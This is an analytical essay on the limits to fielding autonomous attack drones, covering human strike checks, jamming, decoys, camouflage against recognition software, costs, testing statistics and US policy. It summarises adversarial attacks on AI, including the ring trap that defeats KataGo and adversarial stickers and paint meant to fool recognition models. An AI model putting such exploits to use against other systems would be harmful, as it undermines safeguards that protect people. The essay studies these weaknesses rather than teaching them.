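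Most steps of a mission allow a second attempt. A drone that takes a wrong turn can go back, and if a drone misses, the unit can launch another. But an attack on the wrong vehicle can't be undone. Suppose that in the earlier ten-step mission, the first nine steps each succeed 99.3% of the time after checking, and the tenth is an unchecked strike that has the wrong target 5% of the time. About 47 missions in every thousand would then end in an attack on the wrong target. If a person looking at the drone's video just before the strike caught nine in ten of these errors, the number would fall to about five.

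A person is a useful checker here because people and models tend to fail on different things. Kelly and colleagues found that people were most accurate on the visual questions, where models were least accurate. But people looking at a poor image can still share the software's mistake, as the crew did when the fixed-wing interceptor followed a bird. The check also has to happen after the drone has found its target, which requires a working video link in the last seconds of the flight. Fury's commander had already given approval by that point.

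## What happens when an opponent interferes?

Fog may hide a tank from a drone's camera one morning in ten, but a crew with a smoke generator can hide it whenever a drone approaches. Although the software fails in the same way in both cases, the crew looks for the conditions that cause the failure and creates them on purpose.

Most tests measure only bad luck. Let P(s) be how often situation s comes up by itself, and f(s) the chance that the system fails in it. The average failure rate is then

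Σ P(s) f(s)

An opponent who can create any situation can raise the software's failure rate to its rate in the worst situation, however rare that situation used to be. Suppose some software always misses vehicles under a certain kind of net and never misses others, and one vehicle in a hundred has such a net. The software would succeed 99% of the time in a test on ordinary footage. Once the enemy notices the weakness and puts nets on every vehicle, the success rate falls to zero. Drones running the same model would all share this weakness, whereas human pilots make somewhat different mistakes from one another.

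*When Actions Disappear* (2026) tests what happens when agents trained by self-play lose some of their available moves, mostly in small poker games. One version of the experiment removed moves at random, and the other trained an adversary to choose which ones to remove. Targeted removal had 2.2 times the effect of random removal in a game with 50 possible situations, and 4.8 times in one with 5,531. Further training did not help the agents recover.

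### The trap that beat superhuman Go programs

The best-known measurements come from the board game Go. KataGo, a free program that learned by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponents could run KataGo's network to predict its replies. Training them took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and they won over 97% of games against it when it played at superhuman strength.

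These opponents play Go badly, and amateurs beat them. They beat KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the move before. More computation helped only partly. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 36 of 50 games. A Go expert on the research team learned the trap by studying the games and won more than 90% of the time against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

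KataGo was vulnerable despite its great average strength because it had learned from games against itself. Training corrects a mistake when an opponent punishes it, but a copy of KataGo misjudges rings in the same way, so neither side would have had much reason to try the trap. For this reason, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) suspect self-play in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, after ruling out one particular network design as the cause. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues.

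| Defence | What it achieved | What beat it |
|---|---|---|
| A rule against ending the game too early | Stopped an earlier trick in all 1,000 games | The ring trap, in about 96% of games |
| Training on hand-made examples of the ring trap | Stopped the original trap completely | A slightly altered trap, in 92% of games |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | Lost only a few percent of games to attackers it had met | A new attacker, in 81% of games |
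| A different type of neural network | Professional-level play | The same kind of trap |

Attacking also took much less computing than defending. The altered trap took 8% of the computing used for the defence, and the new attacker in the third row took less than 5%. KataGo's developer kept adding examples of the latest tricks to its training, but the May 2024 version still lost 56% of its games to another retrained opponent. The defences did make attacks harder, especially when KataGo had more time to compute. Tseng and colleagues did not try every possible defence.

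Go agents may be unusually easy to exploit. Wang and colleagues suggest that training against a varied population of opponents, as AlphaStar did, might help. The Stratego agent Ataraxos also held up against a champion looking for a flaw, though only for twenty games. But strong agents also fall short of perfect play in simpler games. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) tested agents on Connect Four and Chomp, where a computer can work out the perfect move. The agents won often but kept making mistakes in rare positions that decided the game. Training on the perfect moves removed many of these mistakes, but nobody can supply perfect moves for a battle.

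The Go attacks were possible because the attackers had a copy of the program and it did not change while they practised. A drone's recognition model also stays fixed between updates, and both sides in Ukraine recover crashed drones. But an army can't play millions of practice games against a captured drone in real terrain, so it would probably find weaknesses more slowly. Using a mix of different models also makes attacks harder. Without retraining, the opponent built to beat KataGo won only 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two other superhuman programs.

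### Jamming in Alaska and Ukraine

An enemy can disrupt a drone without knowing anything about its neural network by jamming its radio link or satellite navigation. In June 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit tested small long-range attack drones against jamming near Fort Wainwright in Alaska. Albon (2025) watched the trial and reported in *Jammed and confused* that neither of the two drone makers performed well. On the second day, a Red Dragon drone from the company AV repeatedly failed to find its target under jamming and crashed into a hill, although it had a navigation system that did not need satellites. A drone from the company Dragoon flew past its target, hit the ground and caught fire.

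Stockman's *Drones are key to winning wars now. The U.S. makes hardly any* describes a drone that scanned the ground for a target it had been programmed to recognise, dived and landed about 80 feet from it. Another nose-dived at launch. The second failure suggests immature hardware more than jamming, though Trent Emeneker, who ran the project, said it was too early to separate the effects of jamming from those of software bugs. By the end of the four days of testing, both companies' drones were landing closer to their targets.

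The jammers were weak as well. According to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (2025), much of the Army's equipment was more than 20 years old, built for Iraq and Afghanistan, and had little effect on the drones' control links. The soldiers did better once they concentrated on jamming satellite navigation. The drones therefore struggled against an opponent much less capable than Russia and still learning to use its own equipment. Most of the companies at the event were also flying outside a laboratory for the first time. Realistic jamming tests are rare in the United States because they can disrupt aircraft and nearby towns, and organisers need permission from several agencies.

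The trial comes close to stage 4 of the five-stage scale, since someone was actively interfering, but the published accounts mention no decoys or moving targets. Two Ukrainian companies in the same project tested in Ukraine. One had already met its contract's requirements, and a Russian attack had destroyed the other's factory.

American drones have also failed in Ukraine itself. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that many small American models were expensive, prone to faults and vulnerable to Russian jamming. Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, conceded that its earlier drone had not done well at the front, and the company designed a new one. In November 2025 the Journal reported that Ukrainian soldiers had stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drones in 2024 because they crashed and missed their targets. Anduril answered that such problems are normal in weapons development. Neither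 report isolates the effect of jamming or gives a failure rate that could be compared with that of Ukrainian drones in the same sector.

The American satellite-guided artillery shell Excalibur provides better evidence of what jamming alone can do. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that about 70% of the shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, but only 6% did six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming. The Washington Post, citing Ukrainian assessments, later described a similar fall, to below 10%, but over a period of months.

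Axe argues that terminal guidance, which steers a drone by camera, has since largely removed the weakness that disillusioned Jakub Jajcay with FPV drones. An enemy who cannot stop the drone by cutting its link then has to deceive its camera.

### Decoys

Decoys can work even when the defender eventually recognises them. Russia sends its armed Shaheds together with unarmed drones, which carry a reflector that makes them look similar on radar. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) cites media reports that these decoys made up half of some swarms and cost under $10,000 each, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. An unsure defender has to risk either wasting a missile or letting a power station be hit. Ukraine responded partly with interceptor drones costing about $2,500, which make it affordable to shoot at everything.

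The effect of decoys on recognition software is much less clear. Maurin, who fought at Pokrovsk and now runs a company that makes decoys, writes that he is proposing this effect and has not observed it. He has a commercial reason to claim more, so the admission is credible.

Ukrainian officials say that AI can tell decoys from real equipment. According to *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (Konyk, 2026), the software on medium-range drones compares an object's shape, surface and engine heat with those of real equipment. This is plausible because a plywood launcher has no warm engine, and software can check a thermal image as easily as a colour one. CSIS likewise reported that recognition software can counter decoys that fool the human eye, if developers keep supplying new data from the front. Neither source gives an error rate, and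 the ministry has an interest in persuading Russian troops that decoys are useless.

Russian operators make similar claims. *Без права на ошибку* ("No room for error", 2026), in the Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, describes a screen showing heat sources, an armoured vehicle and antenna masts. The operator knows that only two of them are real. The others are heat lures, a plywood and canvas dummy and false radio emitters.

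Stories like these overstate how often people or software detect decoys, because a crew can tell a journalist about a decoy it spotted but may record a successful strike if it is fooled into destroying one. The side that built the decoy knows it worked, but has no reason to announce it.

Armies keep building decoys, which suggests they find them worthwhile. In November 2026, according to Miller's *Russia 'uses dummy soldiers' to fool Ukrainian drones* (2026), Russian troops were putting mannequins in trenches. The Ukrainian agency УНН reported that the mannequins stood in false firing positions meant to distract drones that use machine vision. In early December, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* described an easily visible dummy launcher near real equipment that was much better hidden. This could fool a person as well as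 a program, since both tend to notice the most obvious object first.

### Zebra trucks and adversarial patterns

In late May 2026, photographs appeared of Russian supply trucks painted with black and white stripes. Ukraine was attacking the supply roads with drones such as the Hornet, whose software picks out possible targets. Stripes make a truck more conspicuous to a person, so experts interviewed by Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty thought the paint was probably aimed at software. *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), from the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, quotes the lab's Todd Humphreys as saying that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the images the model learned from.

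Nobody has published a comparison of losses among striped and ordinary trucks. United24 Media's *Russia's "Zebra" Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* reports that Major Mykola Kolesnyk, a Ukrainian drone commander, said on 3 June that his unit would hit the vehicles however the Russians painted them. He was speaking within days of the first photographs, and a person or a contrast-following tracker would have little trouble with a striped truck anyway. Branka Marijan, a Canadian researcher, pointed out that paint does little against thermal cameras in *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), a France 24 report republished by Modern Ghana.

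Marijan also describes a drawback of retraining the software. A model that has learned to associate bold patterns with military trucks might flag a civilian vehicle with a large logo, so the paint could endanger civilians without protecting the trucks. Even a small rise in such false alarms matters a great deal when real targets are rare.

Stripes are a crude version of an adversarial pattern, an image computed to make a particular neural network fail. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a stop sign and caused a network to misread it in about 85% of the video frames taken from a moving car. But they had full knowledge of that network, and the sign was flat and close to the road. A pattern on a truck has to work despite mud, shadows and changing viewing angles, and has to fool a model that its designer may never have seen. Public evidence doesn't show that anyone has defeated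 a fielded weapon this way. Nets, smoke and plywood are currently cheaper and also fool people.

### How long an advantage lasts

Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to have a "brief shelf life", because developers retrain the model and the other side repaints. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026) reports that swirling patterns appeared soon after the stripes, and cites Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology platform, as saying developers were adapting continuously.

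Suppose that an enemy needs D days to introduce a new trick after an update, and developers need U days to respond. If the enemy waits for each response before trying something else, the software is up to date for a share of the time equal to

D / (D + U)

If an opponent takes 30 days to counter each version of a model and each update takes 10 days, the model is effective 75% of the time. If a slow approval process stretches the update to 180 days, that share falls to 14%. A faster opponent lowers both figures. Response time can therefore matter more than the quality of the original model.

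Available figures suggest that these cycles last weeks or months. Kostiuk and colleagues count eight phases in Ukraine's aerial drone development over four years, or about six months each. Jamming led to drones controlled through fibre-optic cables in 2024, then to wider use of machine vision in 2025. CSIS found that an enemy can copy hardware within weeks, but that encrypting a drone's software slows copying considerably. Encryption should also make it harder for an enemy to practise against a captured model, as the Go researchers did against KataGo.

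How quickly developers can retrain depends on how many images they need. Humphreys speaks of thousands, but the results of Fokkinga and colleagues suggest that a few dozen real photographs, plus rendered images, might be enough. Developers could also add stripes to the 3D models and render as many striped trucks as they need. Waiting for the first clear photographs and loading new software onto thousands of drones may then take longer than the training.

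A policy that learned in a simulator to fly a particular airframe stays useful until the airframe changes, because gravity and drag stay the same. Its skill against an enemy goes out of date faster, because the simulator reflects only what its builders knew about the enemy when they made it, and every new net, frequency or tactic makes it less accurate. An agent trained once in such a simulator and never updated is like the frozen KataGo, facing opponents who keep learning.

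### Losing the link or losing the person

Autonomy protects a drone from jamming, but it removes a person who might notice a trick. Let j be the share of piloted drones that jamming stops, h the share of the rest that pilots steer at real targets, and a the share of autonomous drones that pick a real target. If jamming does not affect the autonomous drones at all, they hit more real targets when

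a > (1 − j)h

If jamming stops 60% of piloted drones and pilots choose correctly 90% of the time, the software needs to choose correctly only 36% of the time to match them. An army that has cheap drones and counts only hits would therefore switch to autonomy long before the software chose as well as a pilot. Euromaidan Press' *So many Ukrainian AI drones are hunting Russian trucks* (2026) reports that Ukrainian units were moving toward AI-assisted drones because Russian jamming could interrupt the control signals of piloted ones.

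The formula ignores what the other drones hit. If they strike plywood, the loss is a few thousand dollars each. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) ("Development can no longer be stopped"), an analysis of the debris showed that the drone had chosen the target itself. Some doubt remains, because debris is better evidence of what the software could do than of what an operator did in the final minute. A pilot might also have attacked the station deliberately, but could at least have recognised it, which a program that follows contrast or a rough outline could not.

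People also fall for tricks. Maurin describes a fake radio call he made in January 2025, pretending to be in a trench near Pokrovsk and asking for help. Two minutes later, Russian soldiers came out of a bunker to check, revealing that they held the position. Still, an amateur Go player can easily see the ring trap that beat KataGo, and a soldier who has watched a road for a week may know that the launcher beside it has never moved.

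Fibre-optic cables keep a person in control despite jamming. Brave1 describes another compromise, in which software suggests targets and a human always authorises the strike. That check needs a working link, so an opponent can jam the link first and then use a decoy that has to fool only the software.

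## What besides the software limits fielding?

Keeping a person in control of a strike requires a working video link, and someone has to buy the equipment for it, carry it to the front and repair it. Kostiuk and colleagues report that Ukraine uses tens of thousands of satellite terminals for this and other purposes, and they count its reliance on a single provider among its main weaknesses. Even perfect software would need drones to run on, people to launch them and officials willing to approve it.

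### Making the drones and finding the parts

Armies count drones in different ways, and some figures are plans, so the numbers below are only a rough comparison.

| Country | Output | Plan or target |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Almost 2 million in 2024 | To buy about 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025 |
| Russia | About 1.5 million in 2024, according to President Putin | 130,000 large drones a year |
| United States | The Army bought about 50,000 a year as of late 2025 | The Army wants at least 1 million over two to three years |
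| China | No official military figure | Unconfirmed reports of an order for almost 1 million attack drones |

The Russian target comes from state plans, described by Bondar, that mostly present drones as civilian or dual-use technology. China's military output is the biggest unknown, but Chinese companies already make most of the world's consumer drones, so its factories could probably outproduce the other three.

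CSIS estimated that Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, or 0.5% of all the drones it bought that year. That share has surely risen since terminal guidance spread in 2025 and 2026. Weapons that choose their own targets are much rarer. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, considers it plausible that hundreds to thousands of them will be operating within the next few years. Even 5,000 would equal about 0.1% of the number of FPV drones Ukraine planned to buy in 2025.

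The price of the extra equipment varies a lot. Credit-card-sized computers like those AIN found on Russian Geran drones have sold for roughly $50 to $100. In 2025 Auterion agreed to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million. That is about $1,500 per kit, more than most FPV drones cost.

Whether a kit is worth its price depends on how much it raises the hit rate. Let d be the price of the drone, m the price of the kit, and s₀ and s₁ the success rates without and with it. A hit costs d/s₀ on average without the kit and (d + m)/s₁ with it, so the kit saves money if

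m < d(s₁/s₀ − 1)

For a $500 drone that succeeds 75% of the time with the kit, the kit is worth up to $2,000 if unaided pilots succeed 15% of the time, the middle of CSIS's range. It is worth only about $370 if they succeed 43% of the time, as Jakub Jajcay's team did. A $100 module pays for itself in both cases, but a $1,500 kit does so only in the first. An army short of pilots might still buy the $1,500 kit, because the formula leaves out the value of a crew's time.

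The chips are easy to get. Bondar examined 705 AI-related components from Russian drones and found that companies headquartered in the United States accounted for 69% of the memory, 57% of the processors and 38% of the sensors. Chinese companies accounted for less than 9% of the total. Most of the components are ordinary commercial parts that distributors sell for cameras and industrial machines, and sanctions have evidently not kept them out of Russian drones. An American brand doesn't mean that the company sold the part to Russia.

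Drone motors and batteries depend heavily on China, which makes roughly 90% of the strong rare-earth magnets the motors need and most of the world's lithium-ion cells. Ukraine has moved much of its drone assembly and some component production home, but Kostiuk and colleagues still list greater supply-chain independence as a condition for further growth. A Chinese export ban would hurt drones with and without AI, so it would limit how many autonomous drones an army could field without changing what they could do.

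### Replicator and its successors

The United States has tried to buy autonomous systems in large numbers. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced Replicator, a programme to field them within two years. Brookings (2025) recounted at the deadline that the drones were to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose, and to operate across land, sea and air, alone or in swarms.

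Replicator's goal was to field multiple thousands of drones within 18 to 24 months. Officials suggested in August 2025 that the military had received hundreds, according to DefenseScoop (2025). MeriTalk described the same figure as major progress because the programme had put thousands more on contract, but drones on contract are not fielded until the factory delivers them. T.S. Allen, who had run the first phase, said the goal had been on track when he left a few months earlier (Maher, 2025, *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*). The exact number is classified (The Washington Times, 2025), but hundreds is far enough below multiple thousands that the programme clearly missed its goal.

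Some of the causes had nothing to do with AI. Responsible Statecraft, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some of the chosen systems were unreliable, too expensive or too slow to make, and that others were unfinished or existed only as a concept. The Pentagon also struggled to buy software that could command large numbers of different drones, a gap the $100 million orchestrator contest is meant to fill.

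The term "autonomous" also overstated how independently the weapons operated. One of the first weapons the Pentagon named for Replicator was the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition. According to Just Security, people largely piloted earlier versions until the final dive.

The Pentagon dissolved Replicator in late 2025 and moved its work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), part of Special Operations Command. The group's budget for fiscal year 2026 was $225.9 million (Defense One, *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare*, 2026). For 2027 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much and more than the $52.8 billion it requested for the Marine Corps (The Cipher Brief). Congress decides how much of that the group gets, and Replicator's record suggests that it could take years to turn the money into factory output and working software.

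The group concentrates on larger one-way attack drones, while a separate effort, Drone Dominance, buys small FPV drones, according to a March 2026 hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee. Drone Dominance grew out of a July 2025 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained that US units lacked the small lethal drones modern war requires. He told each service to set up experimental drone units by 1 September 2025 and to equip forces in the Indo-Pacific first, according to DefenseScoop. In December 2025 the Pentagon set out a plan to buy 30,000 drones at about $5,000 each in the first phase and 150,000 at about $2,300 each in the last.

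Those prices are well above the $200 to $1,000 that small attack drones cost in Ukraine. Part of the difference probably comes from avoiding Chinese parts, which US law largely forbids in military drones.

### Batteries, crews and old software

A small drone's battery limits its range more than its computer does. Suppose a quadcopter draws 720 watts in flight from a 180-watt-hour battery, so it can fly for 15 minutes. A 10-watt guidance module would shorten the flight by about 12 seconds. A 100-watt computer, closer to what a large model needs, would shorten it by nearly two minutes, not counting the effect of its weight. Cold weather that cuts the battery's capacity by a quarter would shorten it by almost four minutes.

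Terminal guidance also saves little labour. In a hypothetical crew, an engineer takes 10 minutes to prepare each drone while a pilot flies the previous one for 20 minutes. The pilot is the bottleneck, and the crew launches three drones an hour. If software flies the last minute, the rate rises to about 3.2. If software flies the whole way, the engineer becomes the bottleneck and the crew launches six an hour. However good the flying software is, exceeding six requires faster preparation, through simpler drones, another engineer or a machine that handles batteries and payloads, which is the kind of work robots still do badly.

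People are also needed to look for targets, decide whether to attack and repair the antennas. Kostiuk and colleagues conclude that current limits in communication and reliability make small teams of people and machines more practical than autonomous swarms. Russia expects to need 1 million drone specialists by 2030, according to Bondar. Many of them would work in civilian jobs, but the forecast suggests that the government doesn't expect software to replace its operators soon.

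Larger aircraft need more people on the ground. In 2011 the Los Angeles Times reported an Air Force estimate that it took 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours. The Air Force hopes to avoid this with its uncrewed Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). Software doesn't need to fly often to stay skilled, as a human pilot does, so the service plans to keep the jets ready on the ground, fly them relatively little and employ fewer maintainers. This is a sensible way to save labour, but if the jets rarely fly, the Air Force will have little evidence of how they fail.

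Drones' software also becomes outdated while they are in storage. If a unit keeps 3,000 drones in stock and uses 100 a day, each one waits 30 days on average. If a new version of the recognition model came out every 10 days, the typical drone would be three versions behind at launch unless somebody updated it at the front. An army with a peacetime stockpile of 100,000 drones that used 20,000 a year in training would launch five-year-old drones with five-year-old batteries. The airframes might still fly, but a model that recognises the vehicles and camouflage of five years earlier would be of doubtful use, so the army would need a quick way to update all the drones in the first days of a war.

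### Proving that failures are rare

If an agent succeeds with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that it succeeds n times in a row is

pⁿ

After n successes and no failures, testers usually find the success rate p that would give such a run a 5% chance, by solving pⁿ = 0.05. For 27 successes, p ≈ 0.895, so testers can be 95% confident that the agent's true success rate exceeds about 89%, but they can't rule out that it fails one time in ten.

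For small failure rates, the formula reduces to the rule of thumb that after n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n. The table gives the exact numbers, and its last column shows how much a single failure adds.

| To show a failure rate below | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

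The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they caused deaths no more often than human drivers do.

The X-62A intercepted a crewed jet 27 times over eight flights in April 2026. Ron Fehlen, who runs the Lockheed Martin division behind the agent, said the tests showed that its AI could "effectively and reliably" turn sensor data into action. The number of attempts is unpublished. If the agent made 27 attempts, the lower limit on its true success rate is 89%. If it made 50, it succeeded 54% of the time, and the lower limit is about 41%.

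Even 27 out of 27 would be weaker evidence than the formula suggests, because the trials were not fully independent. Intercepts on the same flight shared the same weather, crew and sensor settings, so a problem that arises only in haze would have affected all of a flight's intercepts or none. Counting each flight as one trial gives eight successes out of eight, and a lower limit on the success rate of about 69%. The right limit lies somewhere between that and the formula's figure for 27 independent trials. The organisers designed the test to show that a sensor could guide the agent, so this is not a criticism of the test, but "reliably" remains unproven.

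Reaching 2,995 flawless intercepts would take almost 900 flights at the same pace of a little over three per flight. The X-62A made eight flights in a month in that test series, so one aircraft would need about nine years. The developers also couldn't change the software during that time, because a changed agent is, strictly speaking, a new one, and its count would restart from zero.

Simulation can greatly reduce the number of real trials needed when it shows where the agent fails. Suppose millions of simulated intercepts suggest that the agent fails only when the sun is close behind the target, which happens on one flight in 100. To keep the overall failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the agent then has to fail less than one time in ten in those conditions. Showing that takes 29 flawless real trials with the sun close behind the target, compared with almost 3,000 trials if they aren't chosen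 for those conditions.

The saving depends on failures occurring only in low sun, and that assumption came from the simulator. If the real sensor also fails when the target flies over a city, and the simulator's builders did not know this, 29 trials in low sun will miss it. A sound test programme therefore also needs some real trials in ordinary conditions, to check the simulator and to catch failures nobody thought of.

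Cheap drones are much easier to test. Three thousand $500 drones cost $1.5 million, about as much as one or two radar-guided air-to-air missiles. An army at war also accumulates trials through combat use. If Ukraine launched all 4.5 million of its planned FPV drones at a steady rate over a year, it would reach 3,000 in about six hours. But combat records are patchy, and any mistakes harm whoever is there. Frequent updates also make it harder to gather strong evidence of safety, because a team that retrains its model every 10 days has only 10 days to test each version.

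The Pentagon now has fewer people to judge such evidence. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to check, independently of the buyers, whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to about 45. The services' own test units still run the trials, so the cut did not directly reduce the number of flights or shots, but it left fewer people to ask how many attempts it took to get 27 intercepts and whether the target was trying to escape. The timing is awkward because the Pentagon is preparing to buy autonomous systems by the hundred thousand, and each software update raises the question of whether to test again.

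### Getting approval

Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons twice, first before formal development and again before fielding. The review covers whether the weapon performs as intended against realistic opponents, whether operators can stop it, and whether its use would be lawful. When the current version of the directive appeared, an official briefing reporters called it "a clarification, not a major change", according to DoD ManTech.

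The review may never have delayed a weapon. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed it. Either no project had been autonomous and lethal enough to require review, or any that had been received a waiver, which the Deputy Secretary of Defense can grant for urgent military need. After the 2023 revision, the department gave little information about whether any reviews were under way (DefenseScoop, 2023).

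The simplest way to avoid the senior review is to keep an operator's choice in the process. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. That requirement makes the drones semi-autonomous, and removing it would trigger the review.

The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is not always clear. In one example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm after a specific tank formation that a drone spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If it then hunts them down one by one, it is unclear whether the swarm is still attacking the group an operator selected. A commander could honestly call the weapon semi-autonomous at launch and be using it as an autonomous weapon half an hour later.

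CSIS notes that the White House's June 2026 order to rewrite the directive puts the policy on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth, worried that a quick rewrite would shorten testing and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths. He suggested that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into such an incident so that the host country would close its bases to American forces. He also asked whether DAWG had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

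Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, was calmer, telling Breaking Defense that the memorandum contained "a lot more continuity here than change" once one looked past the rhetoric. His view and Gallego's are compatible, because the written standards could stay nearly the same while the time and staff for applying them shrink. Congress may also add its own rules. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel has approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons.

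### A new command and slow diplomacy

Responsibility for American drones has often moved from one office to another. Replicator began under the Defense Innovation Unit and passed to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). The Department of Defense's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* then put DAWG and the counter-drone task force under one manager, though their staff stayed where they were. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone*).

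The Autonomous Warfare Command should reach "initial operational capability" by 1 October 2027, according to a 30 November memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Owen West and Max Strasiser, who run the project to set up the command, wrote the memo. They want to tell the services by 4 December how to create career fields for robotics and to nominate the command's leader by 7 January. Each service will also set up a component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

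A new unified command needs authorisation from Congress. The memo says that if Congress does not pass legislation, the defense secretary can delegate the authorities he already has, which suggests that at least a delay is expected.

A single headquarters could set common standards, so that one unit's control software works with another's drones, and career fields would let people who are good at this work stay in it. The change could also delay the work by a year while staff move offices and renegotiate who buys what. Reaching "operational capability" will show that a headquarters is working, but not how many drones it has or how well they find targets.

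International rules will not limit fielding soon. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already bans blinding lasers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by 2026, but the chair of the talks, Robert in den Bosch, said in March that they would realistically miss that deadline (Al-Monitor, 2026). Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) urged states to open negotiations on a legal instrument ahead of the treaty's review conference in November.

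The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that on 21 November 2026 governments agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons and gave experts two years to draw up a text. They left open whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The convention works by consensus, so either country could block a text it dislikes. A draft in late 2028 would arrive after the new command's target date and about three years after Ukrainian specialists recovered Russian V2U drones with no modem.

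### Which limit binds most?

One way to judge is to imagine removing each limit in turn and asking how many more systems an army could field.

For cheap drones in Ukraine, removing the approval process would change little, because units already choose what to use by what works in combat. Cheaper modules would help somewhat. More trained crews would probably help most, since factories make drones by the million and each still needs people to prepare it, launch it and choose its target. Crews are less of a limit for drones that choose their own targets. The main limit on those is how many wrong targets an army will accept, and Russia appears willing to accept a great many.

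In the United States, the obstacle for cheap drones has been buying them. The Pentagon's Replicator program had money, a deadline and senior support, but it delivered hundreds of drones instead of the thousands it had promised. Even with unlimited $500 drones, the Pentagon would soon run short of crews, as Ukraine has.

Combat aircraft are different because each one costs so much. The Air Force has spoken of roughly $25 million to $30 million for an early CCA, enough to buy at least 50,000 drones at $500 each. An army can learn from losing cheap drones, but an air force can't learn much that way from jets. The first CCAs can enter service as remotely directed aircraft without any learned combat skill, so their timing depends on production. When anyone will trust a learned agent to fight in them depends on testing. A few dozen jets flying hard trials every day, against pilots who are trying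 to beat them, would do much more to show whether the agent can be trusted than building a thousand airframes.
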